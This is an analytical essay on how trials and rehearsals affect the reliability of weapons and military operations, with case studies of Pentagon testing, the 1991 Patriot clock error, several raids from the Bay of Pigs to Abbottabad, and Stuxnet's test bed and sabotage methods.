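A better initial design also reduces the need for trials. If the risk of exposure is 5 percent and an untested weapon already has an 80 percent chance of working, a planner would do best to skip trials. But it is hard for the planner to know that the chance is 80 percent rather than 50. Trials provide evidence of a weapon's reliability as well as improving it, though a few trials provide little evidence. Even if all four trials in the example succeeded, the zero-failure rule would support a reliability of only 47 percent.

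The model leaves out the planners' option to call off the attack if they notice that the enemy has seen a trial, which is better than failing. Exposure may also do less harm than the model implies, as it did for the British at Cambrai.

Planners can run as many trials as they like in a private test bed, but those trials can't remove the risk that comes from differences between the test bed and the real target (the fidelity gap). If these differences account for 20 percentage points of the original 50 percent chance of failure, trials in the test bed can never raise the chance of success above 80 percent.

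| Trials | Nobody can see them, no fidelity gap | 5% risk of exposure per trial | Private test bed with a fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 68% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 57% | 77% |
| 20 | 99% | 36% | 80% |

The imperfect test bed is still better than trials the enemy might see, and would remain so until the gap accounted for about 35 of the 50 points. After ten trials, though, planners would gain more from studying the target than from further testing. Ten more trials would raise the chance of success from 77 to 80 percent, while information that halved the gap would raise it to 86 percent.

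### From engineers' tests to soldiers' tests

The Pentagon has measured this kind of gap because it tests most big weapons twice. Engineers first run developmental tests to check and fix the design, then ordinary troops try the weapon in an operational test.

Weapons often do worse in soldiers' hands than in engineers' tests. The National Research Council presents a comparison of 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004 and concludes that reliability estimates from these developmental tests are often too optimistic. It suggests this is probably because the tests use highly trained operators, leave out the enemy, follow a script that the operators often know in advance, and replace some functions with simulations.

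Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, told the panel about a vehicle whose turret problems accounted for 8 percent of its failure rate in the developmental test and 60.4 percent in the operational test. In the developmental test the vehicle stood still, drew its electricity from the base, and was operated by the contractor's technicians. In the operational test soldiers drove it on its own power.

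Analysts had also reweighted the developmental results to match how soldiers were expected to use the vehicle. This raised the turret's share to 23.9 percent, which covered less than a third of the difference. It's only one vehicle, but the analysts knew the test was unrealistic, and their correction was still much too small.

New American weapons often fall short of their reliability requirements in testing. The National Research Council reports that half of the 52 systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full production. The Pentagon estimates that 41 percent of operational tests of its largest programs met their reliability requirements in 1985–1990, and only 20 percent did in 1996–2000. But the head of its test office told the same panel that only 30 percent of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate the required reliability.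 These figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because some are for tests and others for systems, and a system may fail one test and pass a later one.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that long supported the test office, also found in a 2015 assessment that only about half of systems met their requirements. The reasons it listed included too little testing by developers and failure to fix serious problems found in early tests. It also blamed unrealistic requirements, so a weapon that misses a requirement isn't always bad.

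The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judges whether a weapon is effective, meaning it can do its job, and whether it is suitable, meaning roughly that it will be in working order when troops need it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable. These results look worse than those of the previous nine years, when the office found 53 percent effective and 48 percent suitable. A new Navy radar jammer, for example, performed at least as well as the old one against the threats in its tests, FlightGlobal reports, but the office called it unsuitable, mainly because it was still unreliable.

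These samples are small. If nothing had changed since the earlier years, chance alone would produce 4 or fewer effective systems out of 11 about 20 percent of the time, and 3 or fewer suitable systems out of 13 about 6 percent of the time. The decline in suitability is therefore more likely to be real than the decline in effectiveness. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, DOT&E did not have enough data to judge at least one of the main qualities it assesses.

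In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed national missile defense, contributed to the cuts.

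The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee testing. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office oversaw 173 programs in 2025, down from 265 in 2024. Some of the dropped programs had been cancelled or merged with others. By January 2026, the office had regained some staff and had 45 authorized civilian posts.

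Two Democratic members of Congress complained in an August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had still not produced an analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The cuts probably don't explain the poor results of fiscal 2025, since engineers had designed those weapons years earlier. A more likely effect is that the testing office will catch fewer faults before troops encounter them.

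### The Patriot in 1991

The American Patriot missile became famous in the Gulf War of 1991 for shooting down Iraqi Scud missiles, a job it had never done in combat. Its designers had built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia and Israel the batteries mostly stayed in one place, and some ran for days.

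When the Patriot's radar spotted something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would be a moment later and searched only a small region of sky around that point, called the range gate. The prediction required the exact time, which the computer's clock counted in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits, so it cut the number short and lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick.

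According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the timing error was 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours, which shifted the range gate by 55 meters. After 100 hours, the error was 0.3433 seconds and the shift was 687 meters. The error should have canceled out when the computer subtracted one time from another. The mathematician Robert Skeel later explained that it didn't because programmers had installed a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the software, so the computer was comparing accurate times with less accurate ones.

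On February 11, Israeli crews told the US Army that data from their Patriots showed the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. At 50 percent, the system would lose a Scud completely. Because the shift grew steadily with time, the Army could easily have calculated that it would reach that point after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never did so because they assumed American crews did not run their batteries for that long.

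Army officials corrected the Patriot's software and released the new version on February 16, 1991. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. On February 25 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud came in. The computer searched the wrong part of the sky, so the battery never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks. The corrected software arrived the next day. Until then, crews could have prevented the problem by restarting the system every few hours, which took about a minute.

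No number of short trials would have found this fault. A Patriot could have passed 59 two-hour tests, and every battery in the army would still have failed after running for 100 hours. A single trial lasting a day or more would have been enough. The army could have run one at home without revealing anything to Iraq, but it ran an endurance test only after the war.

The number of Scuds the Patriot stopped is still disputed. In mid-February 1991, President George H. W. Bush said it had intercepted 41 of 42. The army later claimed success in about 80 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, then lowered the figures to 70 and 40 percent. In a second report in 1992, GAO found strong evidence in only about 9 percent of engagements that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. The true rate could be higher, because Patriots may also have succeeded in engagements where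 the evidence was weaker.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT studied television footage and concluded that the Patriot had hit very few warheads, possibly none. Its defenders replied that ordinary cameras were too slow to show what happened at such high speeds. A group of physicists who reviewed the argument in the late 1990s mostly sided with Postol and Lewis, so the true hit rate was probably far below the army's figures.

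The Patriot had reportedly hit its target in all 17 prewar interception tests. By the zero-failure rule, that would show a reliability of at least 84 percent, but only against the targets on the test range. Iraqi engineers had modified their Scuds to fly farther, and many of the missiles broke up on the way down, which Iraq had apparently not planned. The pieces acted as decoys, and the warheads swerved unpredictably.

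American commanders could have collected much better evidence during the war. Portable data recorders were available, but the commanders chose not to attach them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down.

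## Rehearsed and unrehearsed operations, 1961 to 2011

Planners of a one-time operation cannot test their plan by raiding the target repeatedly, so they usually rehearse in a test bed or practice the parts separately.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

On April 17, 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's southern coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had recruited them and trained them in Guatemala. Within days Castro's forces had killed more than 100 of them and captured nearly 1,200.

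The exiles had little chance to rehearse the Bay of Pigs landing. President Kennedy rejected the original site in mid-March as too conspicuous, and the CIA drew up a new plan in a few days. If the landing failed, the exiles were to escape to the Escambray Mountains and fight as guerrillas. The original site was close to those mountains, but the Bay of Pigs was about 80 miles away across a swamp, and few of the men had trained as guerrillas.

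Secrecy kept out people who might have objected. The CIA's covert branch did not consult the agency's own analysts, and the secretary of state would not let his department's intelligence chief study the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did send a team of officers to Guatemala in February. The team put the odds against a surprise landing at 85 to 15 and warned that a single armed aircraft could sink most of the invasion fleet.

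Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, Guatemalan and American newspapers had reported on the training camps for Cuban exiles, so Castro expected an attack. An air raid on April 15 missed several of his working planes. Kennedy canceled a second raid to hide the American role, and on the morning of the landing Castro's pilots sank one supply ship and drove another aground. Landing boats also tore open on coral that CIA photo analysts had mistaken for seaweed.

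Richard Bissell, who ran the Bay of Pigs operation, blamed the canceled air raid, while the CIA's inspector general blamed the agency's own planning. Another raid might have helped the exiles hold out longer, but it's hard to see how they could have beaten an army and militia more than a hundred times their number. A rehearsal might have exposed some of the problems with the boats, and an informed critic with a map could have spotted most of the plan's other problems.

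### Son Tay, 1970

In May 1970, American analysts studying aerial photographs found a camp at Son Tay, west of Hanoi, that held American prisoners of war. The rescue team trained in Florida, partly because the heat and humidity resembled North Vietnam's, according to Hurlburt Field's *Son Tay raid remembered nearly four decades later*. They had a full-size copy of the camp made of posts and cloth. *Groupthink, Politics, and the Decision to Attempt the Son Tay Rescue* (Amidon 2005) counts 170 rehearsals, including some at night with live ammunition. The aircrews flew more than 1,000 hours of practice, which they needed because the transport planes guiding the helicopters had to fly at 105 knots, only 10 knots above their stall speed.

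Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018) calls it a myth that the trainers took the mock-up down every day before Soviet satellites passed over, a popular story that Amidon repeats. The lead navigator, John Gargus, said this was unnecessary because American reconnaissance photographs had shown that the site looked like a stockyard under repair from above. An analyst who saw the mock-up in a satellite photograph probably wouldn't have recognized it.

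The raid took place early on November 21. One helicopter crash-landed inside the camp as planned, though it hit trees that had grown since the planning began. Another landed the ground commander and about 20 men at the wrong compound, 400 meters away. The rest of the raiders switched to a backup plan. According to Oettinger, mission commander Leroy Manor later wrote that every man had known his task in each contingency. The raiders left in under half an hour with two minor injuries, but they freed no prisoners because the camp was empty.

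Barnett (2015) points out in *The Son Tay Raid, need for special operations forces* that North Vietnam moved the prisoners in mid-July, just as the Joint Chiefs approved the idea of a rescue. Almost all the training therefore took place after the prisoners had left. The Joint Contingency Task Group's *Training Plan*, which cites a message from August, still describes their presence at Son Tay as confirmed.

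If all 170 rehearsals had gone perfectly, the zero-failure rule would have supported a reliability of about 98 percent, but only for raids on the replica in Florida. Planners promised Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, a "95 to 97 percent assurance of success". Amidon notes that the officers who made the final decision used this figure as the chance of completing the raid safely. Hours before launch, the head of military intelligence brought in two equal stacks of evidence, one suggesting that the prisoners were there and the other that they had left. If the prisoners were as likely to have left as to be there, the chance of rescuing anyone was less than half.

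Amidon blames groupthink, a close group's tendency to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement, which the psychologist Irving Janis had described in a study of the Bay of Pigs. Kissinger later wrote that nobody had told the White House the camp might be empty. But the raid could have been worth trying even at poor odds, since reports suggested that prisoners were dying. It also had an unplanned benefit, because North Vietnam moved its American prisoners into Hanoi, where many left solitary confinement for shared cells.

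### The Suez Canal, 1973

After the 1967 war, Israel held the east bank of the Suez Canal and built a sand wall along it, up to about 60 feet high. Egypt's army needed gaps in the wall before it could get tanks across. Explosives and artillery worked poorly. A young engineer who had worked on the Aswan High Dam suggested washing the sand away with pumps. The army tried this on its own sand banks and then bought several hundred pumps from Britain and West Germany.

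For years, Egyptian units practiced the Suez Canal crossing on similar water, including a stretch where the canal splits and Egypt held both banks of one branch. Many soldiers learned a single task, such as assembling one section of a bridge, and repeated it until it was routine.

Israeli observers could see much of this. By most accounts, Egypt also called up its reserves about 20 times in 1973 and sent them home again. In the spring, Israel had responded to signs of war with an expensive partial mobilization, and no attack came. When Egypt announced another exercise in the fall, Israeli intelligence mostly believed it. Even if Israel had known that one of 21 mobilizations would lead to war, the chance that any given one would do so was only about 5 percent.

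A trial that the enemy watches may reveal the attacker's methods and still help conceal the date. This cover doesn't always work. It failed for Russia, which described its buildup around Ukraine as exercises before invading in 2022. Egypt also benefited from Israel's mistaken theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles for striking deep inside Israel. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Israel's southern command, wrote twice in the week before the attack that the exercise might be cover for one, but his superior did not pass the warnings on. The night before the attack, a well-placed spy finally convinced Israel's leaders that it was coming.

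The Egyptians attacked on the afternoon of October 6. Within about a day they had some 100,000 men and 1,000 tanks across the canal. Egypt reported fewer than 300 dead in the crossing, though its planners had feared many thousands. The worst technical trouble came in the south, where the bank contained more clay and the pumps turned it into deep mud. The rehearsals had not reproduced this condition. Soil samples might have revealed it, but they would have had to come from the Israeli side.

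The rehearsed plan covered the crossing and the defense of a strip several miles deep, mostly within range of Egypt's antiaircraft missiles. Syria, which had attacked Israel at the same time, was soon in trouble and wanted help. On October 14 President Anwar Sadat ordered an advance deeper into Sinai, over the objections of his chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly. Egypt lost about 250 tanks that day and Israel a few dozen at most. As with the German plan of 1914, the well-practiced opening went much better than what followed. Egypt had moved armored reserves across the canal for the advance, which made it easier for the Israelis to cross in the other direction the following night. By the time the fighting stopped, the Israelis had surrounded one of Egypt's two armies in Sinai.

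### Iran, 1980

On April 24, 1980, the United States tried to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. Eight helicopters took off from an aircraft carrier to fly nearly 600 nautical miles, low and at night, to a desert landing site called Desert One. They were to meet transport planes there, refuel and pick up the rescue team. The mission needed six working helicopters to continue, but only five were left. While the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the transport planes, and eight men died.

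The force trained for more than five months but never rehearsed the whole plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), often called the Holloway report after the admiral who led the review, found that every part had been practiced, but by different units and often in places far apart. The force tested the refueling with only two transport planes and four helicopters, so nobody had experienced the noise, dust and crowding of the full site. On the night of the mission, some pilots did not know who was giving them orders. Holloway's group thought that a full rehearsal would probably have exposed such problems, but that better command at Desert One would not have changed the outcome.

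Secrecy also kept information from people who needed it. The weather team had a table showing how often dust hung in the air in that part of Iran, but it had no direct contact with the pilots, who flew into two dust clouds that nobody had warned them about. One pilot turned back with failed instruments about 25 minutes from clear air. Because the force was keeping radio silence, he didn't know how close he was, and he later said that he would probably have gone on if he had.

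Another crew had already abandoned its helicopter in the desert after a warning light indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade. The reviewers found that this model had never had such a crack in more than 38,000 hours of flight, and the manufacturer's analysis suggested that even a cracked blade would last for hours. The crew did not know this. In both cases the American forces had the information that the crew lacked, as the factory had for five of the faults that von Hippel and Tyre studied. The third helicopter had a hydraulic failure that nobody could repair in time.

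*How many helicopters?*

Suppose each helicopter has a 75 percent chance of arriving in working order, independently of the others. There are 28 ways for exactly six of the eight to work, eight ways for seven to work and one way for all eight. The chance of having at least six is therefore

28 × 0.75^6 × 0.25^2 + 8 × 0.75^7 × 0.25 + 0.75^8 ≈ 0.31 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.68

The teaching slides *Applied Probability and Simulation to Understand Risk in Operation Eagle Claw* (2021) give this result and find that 11 helicopters would have raised the chance of having enough to 97 percent. McLemore, Doheney and colleagues use the same assumption in *Moving Toward A Holistic, Rigorous, Analytical Readiness Framework* and put the risk of having too few at 32 percent.

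The answer depends heavily on the 75 percent figure. Only five of the eight helicopters were usable in the end, or 62.5 percent, though eight helicopters on one bad night are a very small sample.

| Helicopters sent | Chance of at least six, if each is 75% reliable | Chance of at least six, if each is 62.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 37% |
| 9 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 92% | 69% |
| 11 | 97% | 81% |
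| 12 | 99% | 88% |

The slides suggest that planners chose eight helicopters because three-quarters of eight is six. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, however, planners raised the number from four to six, then seven, then eight as the rescue force grew, relying on experienced pilots' judgment and 18 months of fleet records. A partly declassified copy of the full review, posted by the National Security Archive, adds that they had been led to believe the mechanical risk was lower than it was. Yet the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Joint Task Force* shows that the task force had at one point put its mechanical ability to complete the mission at only 60 to 70 percent, and Iran's ability to stop it at 15 to 30 percent. If those risks were independent, the plan had roughly a 42 to 60 percent chance of working.

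Holloway's group thought that planners free of other constraints would have asked for 10 to 12 helicopters, and that the carrier had room for more. But extra helicopters would have helped less with the dust, which delayed every helicopter that got through, some by up to 85 minutes. The reviewers warned that even with six working helicopters, the late start could have led to something worse than an aborted mission.

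Holloway's group found secrecy the hardest issue to judge because it had worked: Iran did not discover the operation until the Americans had gone. Odom, in *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, was harsher about the planning. He called it "wholly inexcusable" to send the helicopters without transport planes to guide them, which the Son Tay raid had used. Holloway's group agreed that with guide planes, the pilot who turned back would probably have reached Desert One.

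### McRaven's theory

In 1993 William McRaven, an officer in the Navy SEALs, wrote a master's thesis on why small forces sometimes beat larger ones in strong defensive positions. He expanded it into a book, *Spec Ops*, two years later. His central idea is relative superiority, the point at which a small attacking force gains a decisive advantage over its enemy. The attackers are in most danger between reaching the first defenses and gaining that advantage, so they need to keep that interval as short as possible. McRaven argues that good preparation can reduce Clausewitz's friction to a manageable level. The plan should be simple, secret and well rehearsed, and the attackers should act with surprise, speed and a clear sense of purpose.

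McRaven tested the theory on eight operations. Six came from the Second World War: the German capture of the Belgian fort of Eben Emael, the Italian attack on British battleships at Alexandria, the British raid on the docks at Saint-Nazaire, the German rescue of Mussolini, the British midget submarine attack on the battleship Tirpitz, and the American raid on the Cabanatuan prison camp. The other two were Son Tay and Israel's rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976.

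The attack on Eben Emael in May 1940 was also a successful debut, the first use in combat of both gliders and shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armor. Fewer than 90 Germans landed on top of the fort and disabled most of its important guns. According to The Objective Standard, the force's leader, Rudolf Witzig, told McRaven that he had obtained blueprints from a German subcontractor who helped build the fort, and that the force practiced on a field that copied its layout. Two of the 11 gliders, including Witzig's, came down early, but the rest of the force carried on without him.

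McRaven deliberately chose missions that had succeeded, as Sandboxx's *Spec Ops* explains, and he treated Son Tay as one of them. That makes it hard to tell how much the principles matter. If all eight forces rehearsed, that might be why they won, or nearly every raiding force might rehearse, including those that lose. McRaven also interviewed veterans, which can add to the bias because survivors of famous successes may remember their preparations as better than they were.

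A better test would compare these missions with failures. The Iran mission seems to fit the theory, because the plan was complicated and nobody rehearsed all of it, but anyone who knows a mission failed can easily find a principle it broke. Two of the principles also conflicted in Iran, since the desire for secrecy was a main reason nobody held a full rehearsal. Relative superiority is hard to test too. Navy Reads (2018) quotes a description of it as necessary for success but no guarantee, and almost any small force that wins will seem to have had a decisive advantage at some point.

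### Abbottabad, 2011

By 2011 McRaven led the command responsible for the most secret American raids, and he applied his own advice in planning the attack on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden was living. The raiders practiced for weeks on full-size copies in the United States, including one at an altitude similar to Abbottabad's. The United States kept the plan from Pakistan, so the raiders could not practice the approach over the real compound.

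The practice copy of the compound reportedly had chain-link fencing where the real one had solid walls, some as high as 18 feet. A hovering helicopter pushes air downward. That air can escape sideways through a fence, but solid walls can send it back up into the rotor, reducing its lift. When the first helicopter tried to hover over the yard on May 2, in warmer air than expected, it began to sink. The pilot brought it down with its tail on a wall, and nobody was badly hurt.

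Pilots already understood this effect, and the planners knew about the walls from photographs, so a more careful planner could have foreseen the problem or found it by covering the fence with plywood. But the story comes from press accounts that relied partly on unnamed officials, and the warm air may have mattered as much as the walls.

The second helicopter landed outside instead, and the raiders blasted their way in. McRaven had spare helicopters waiting, partly because officials remembered the failed rescue mission in Iran, and one of them picked up the stranded men. The raiders killed bin Laden and left after about 40 minutes. Rehearsal and spare equipment helped them recover from the crash, but finding bin Laden there was partly luck. Analysts had put the chance of his being there at anywhere from about 40 to 95 percent, and President Obama later described it as roughly 50-50. The evidence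 before the Son Tay raid had been similarly divided.

The raiders blew up the damaged helicopter, but its tail survived outside the wall. Photographs of the tail gave the public its first look at a Black Hawk modified to be quieter and harder to detect on radar. Pakistan reportedly let Chinese engineers examine the wreckage.

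## Stuxnet, its test bed and later attacks on industrial equipment

A few years before the Abbottabad raid, the United States and Israel reportedly practiced on a copy of Iran's uranium plant at Natanz to prepare a computer program that would damage the plant's machinery. The copy was reportedly much better than the one the Abbottabad raiders trained on, which had the wrong walls. Security researchers discovered the program in 2010 and named it Stuxnet. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, calls it the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border.

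### How a centrifuge cascade works

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can keep a chain reaction going. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90. To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feed it into a centrifuge, a tall, thin tube that spins more than 1,000 times a second. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate toward the wall, so the gas nearer the center has a slightly higher share of uranium-235.

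One centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. The centrifuges in each stage work side by side and share pipes. Each stage sends its richer gas to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the previous one. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the cascades at Natanz, each with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Fresh gas entered partway along, and enriched uranium came out at one end and waste at the other. Ralph Langner runs a small German industrial security company, and he and his staff did much of the work of deciphering Stuxnet.

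Iran's centrifuges were copies of an old European design that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen and later sold. They broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who put the failure rate at up to 10 percent a year.

Iran could build centrifuges faster than they crashed, so it accepted the losses and designed the plant around them. A sensor on each centrifuge detected vibration, and valves cut off a failing centrifuge from the pipes while the rest kept running. If this happened to several centrifuges in the same stage, gas built up, so Iranian engineers added another valve to each stage to release the excess. Langner thinks Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this protection system.

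### One attack on pressure and another on speed

Stuxnet's makers wrote two quite different attacks. The earlier one, which reached Natanz in 2007, used the centrifuges' protection system to attack them. It closed many of the valves while gas kept flowing into the cascade, which raised the pressure. The gas would then press harder on the spinning rotors and might solidify on their walls, throwing them off balance. Meanwhile, operators in the control room saw a 21-second recording of normal readings, played on a loop.

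Langner thinks the attackers wanted to strain the centrifuges' rotors so that they broke later, apparently for ordinary reasons, rather than wreck the plant all at once. The malware monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before it caused mass destruction, which would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. Iran also had thousands of spare centrifuges. Langner estimates that destroying every working one would have delayed Iran by no more than about two years, roughly as long as he thinks the slow sabotage did.

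The later attack, which began in 2009, sped up the centrifuges' rotors by about a third for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again. Too much speed can burst a rotor, and certain lower speeds make it shake. This attack was much simpler than the first and much easier to notice. Langner points out that staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together if they had taken off their ear protection.

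Many accounts conflate Stuxnet's two attacks, one on pressure and one on rotor speed. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) described Stuxnet playing back recorded readings while the centrifuges spun out of control. According to Langner's later analysis, only the pressure attack used a recording. The speed attack suspended the normal control program, so any screen displaying rotor speeds would have kept showing the last normal figure.

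### Where the attackers tested it

Most of what the public knows about the tests comes from unnamed officials and experts. Broad and colleagues reported in the New York Times that Israel had run centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's and tried Stuxnet on them at Dimona, the desert complex at the center of its undeclared nuclear arms program. Their most direct source was an anonymous American expert on nuclear intelligence. The historian Avner Cohen told them that Dimona had long had centrifuges, but that he had no specific knowledge of Israel's part in Stuxnet.

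Broad and colleagues were less sure about American tests. After Libya gave up its nuclear program in late 2003, the United States moved Libya's centrifuges, which had the same design as Iran's, to a laboratory in Tennessee. By early 2004, experts assembled by the CIA were calling for a secret plant to study the machine's weaknesses. Broad and colleagues wrote only that the resulting plant "may also have played a role" in testing Stuxnet.

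The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book about Stuxnet, later gave a firmer account. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) reports that a test in the United States in early 2006 showed the sabotage could work, and that President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results.

Langner argues from the code and the physics that Stuxnet was too complicated to have had any chance of working without thorough tests. He also says the attackers must have tested it on a complete working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed.

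The reporting matches the inference only in part. Broad and colleagues described spinning centrifuges but did not say whether they contained gas. They also dated the Dimona tests to about 2009 and 2010, more than a year after the pressure attack reached Natanz, so those tests probably concerned the speed attack. Langner established what careful attackers would have needed, but these attackers may have had less.

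A working copy was hard to build even with the right parts. The Tennessee laboratory sent some of its centrifuges to England for joint tests with the British, who reportedly couldn't get them to spin properly. Cohen's sources told him that Israel had succeeded, but with great difficulty.

Khan's customers had all bought much the same centrifuge, so the attackers could practice on one nearly identical to Iran's. But much of the equipment around the centrifuges was Iran's own, including the improvised relief valves and monitoring software that Langner found amateurish. Albright and colleagues noted that even the IAEA did not know which devices set the speed of the motors. Nobody could have worked out such details from the general principles of uranium enrichment, so someone had to collect them. According to Zero Day, a Dutch agent secretly installed the program at the plant in the fall of 2007.

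### Did the pressure attack disappoint its makers?

The pressure attack targeted six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that it could have destroyed up to 30 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, or 54 if it also blocked the outlets and the centrifuges where the gas entered failed too.

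The analysts also looked for damage at Natanz. Up to 20 percent of the centrifuges (about 30 in 164) crashed when the plant began operating, but the analysts conceded that incompetent operators could have caused this. The plant also used more gas than its output of enriched uranium required during most of 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009. If the program arrived only in the fall of 2007, it can't explain most of that year's waste. The sharp drop in enrichment per centrifuge around the end of 2008 is better evidence, though ordinary breakdowns could also have caused it.

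The analysts thought the switch to the speed attack showed that Stuxnet's operators wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the pressure attack could. Langner had at first assumed that the simple speed attack came before the complicated pressure attack, and was surprised to learn that it came after. He says the operators may have switched because the pressure attack did nothing, because it destroyed centrifuges only by accident, or because somebody just wanted to try something new. He also suspects that a different group with more interest in cyber warfare had taken over.

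The attackers may also have lost their means of getting the program into the plant. Someone had to carry the early version in on a computer or a memory stick, while the later one could copy itself from computer to computer. Losing a courier would explain the new delivery method but not the change in what the program did once inside. A change at the plant would not easily explain that either. Langner notes that even a small change to the cascades would have made the pressure attack useless, but by his account Iran kept the same layout until 2012.

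Outsiders can't be certain whether this was a debut failure, because they don't know what the planners expected. But if the first attack had been doing everything the team wanted in complete secrecy, the team would have had little reason to replace it with a cruder one that was easier to notice. The pressure attack probably did some damage, but less than its makers had hoped.

### The damage at Natanz

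In a preliminary assessment based on IAEA inspection reports, Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak. At a normal failure rate of 10 percent a year, it would have lost a little over 200 in three months, so 1,000 was well above the usual number.

Most of the trouble was in the second section Iran built. Twelve of its 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six were by November, and the Iranians had disconnected 11 by early 2010. Faulty parts could also have caused this, but Albright and colleagues did not see why faulty centrifuges would have run for so long before failing. The older section showed no obvious damage, perhaps because its control system escaped infection or because its operators replaced broken centrifuges quickly.

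Broad and colleagues found it curious that part of Stuxnet was apparently written for 984 linked centrifuges, exactly the number Iran had taken out of service by late 2009. But Iran shut down whole cascades, and any six contain 984 centrifuges, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Broad and colleagues also estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, while the institute's figure was "over ten percent". The estimates probably differ because 984 is 20 percent of the roughly 4,900 centrifuges that were enriching uranium in mid-2009, but only 11 percent of all those installed at the peak.

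While this was happening, Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, and it stayed higher in the following months. Albright and colleagues note that output was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce, so Iran might have produced more without the sabotage. By Langner's count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock.

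In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that technical difficulties could delay an Iranian bomb until 2015. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, also said that Iran's program had slipped by several years, but she credited sanctions. Both had reasons to sound optimistic, and neither separated Stuxnet's effect from the program's other problems.

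### How Stuxnet got out

The pressure attack stayed secret for years. Somebody submitted a copy to an online virus scanner in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The speed attack stayed secret for about a year. Copies began to appear around the world in mid-2009, and in the summer of 2010 a little-known Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, noticed one and told the rest of the industry. The new version still contained a disabled copy of the pressure attack. Leaving it in was a mistake, and Langner thinks the earlier version might otherwise never have been discovered.

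Langner thinks contractors carried Stuxnet out of Natanz on their own computers to other customers, whose networks were linked to still more companies. In a popular account, a programming error let it jump from an infected controller to an engineer's laptop and then onto the internet. Langner says this is impossible because the code on the controllers could not spread to other computers. About 100,000 computers were infected. They sent information back to the attackers, which suggests that the attackers expected Stuxnet to spread and accepted the risk.

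The attackers had built no way to remove Stuxnet from controllers it had already infected. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications company cut the connection to the attackers' servers, so they could no longer change or monitor anything. Stuxnet continued to harm Iran after its discovery, because Iranian engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage whenever something broke.

### A small gain for the effort?

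Lindsay argued that Stuxnet was so complicated to build that such attacks would slightly strengthen countries that were already strong. The attackers needed centrifuges, spies and years of work, and even then could not be sure of the result. Lindsay concluded that attack was harder and defense easier than people had assumed. Many commentators had expected that, after Stuxnet, small countries and even criminals would be able to cripple great powers through the internet.

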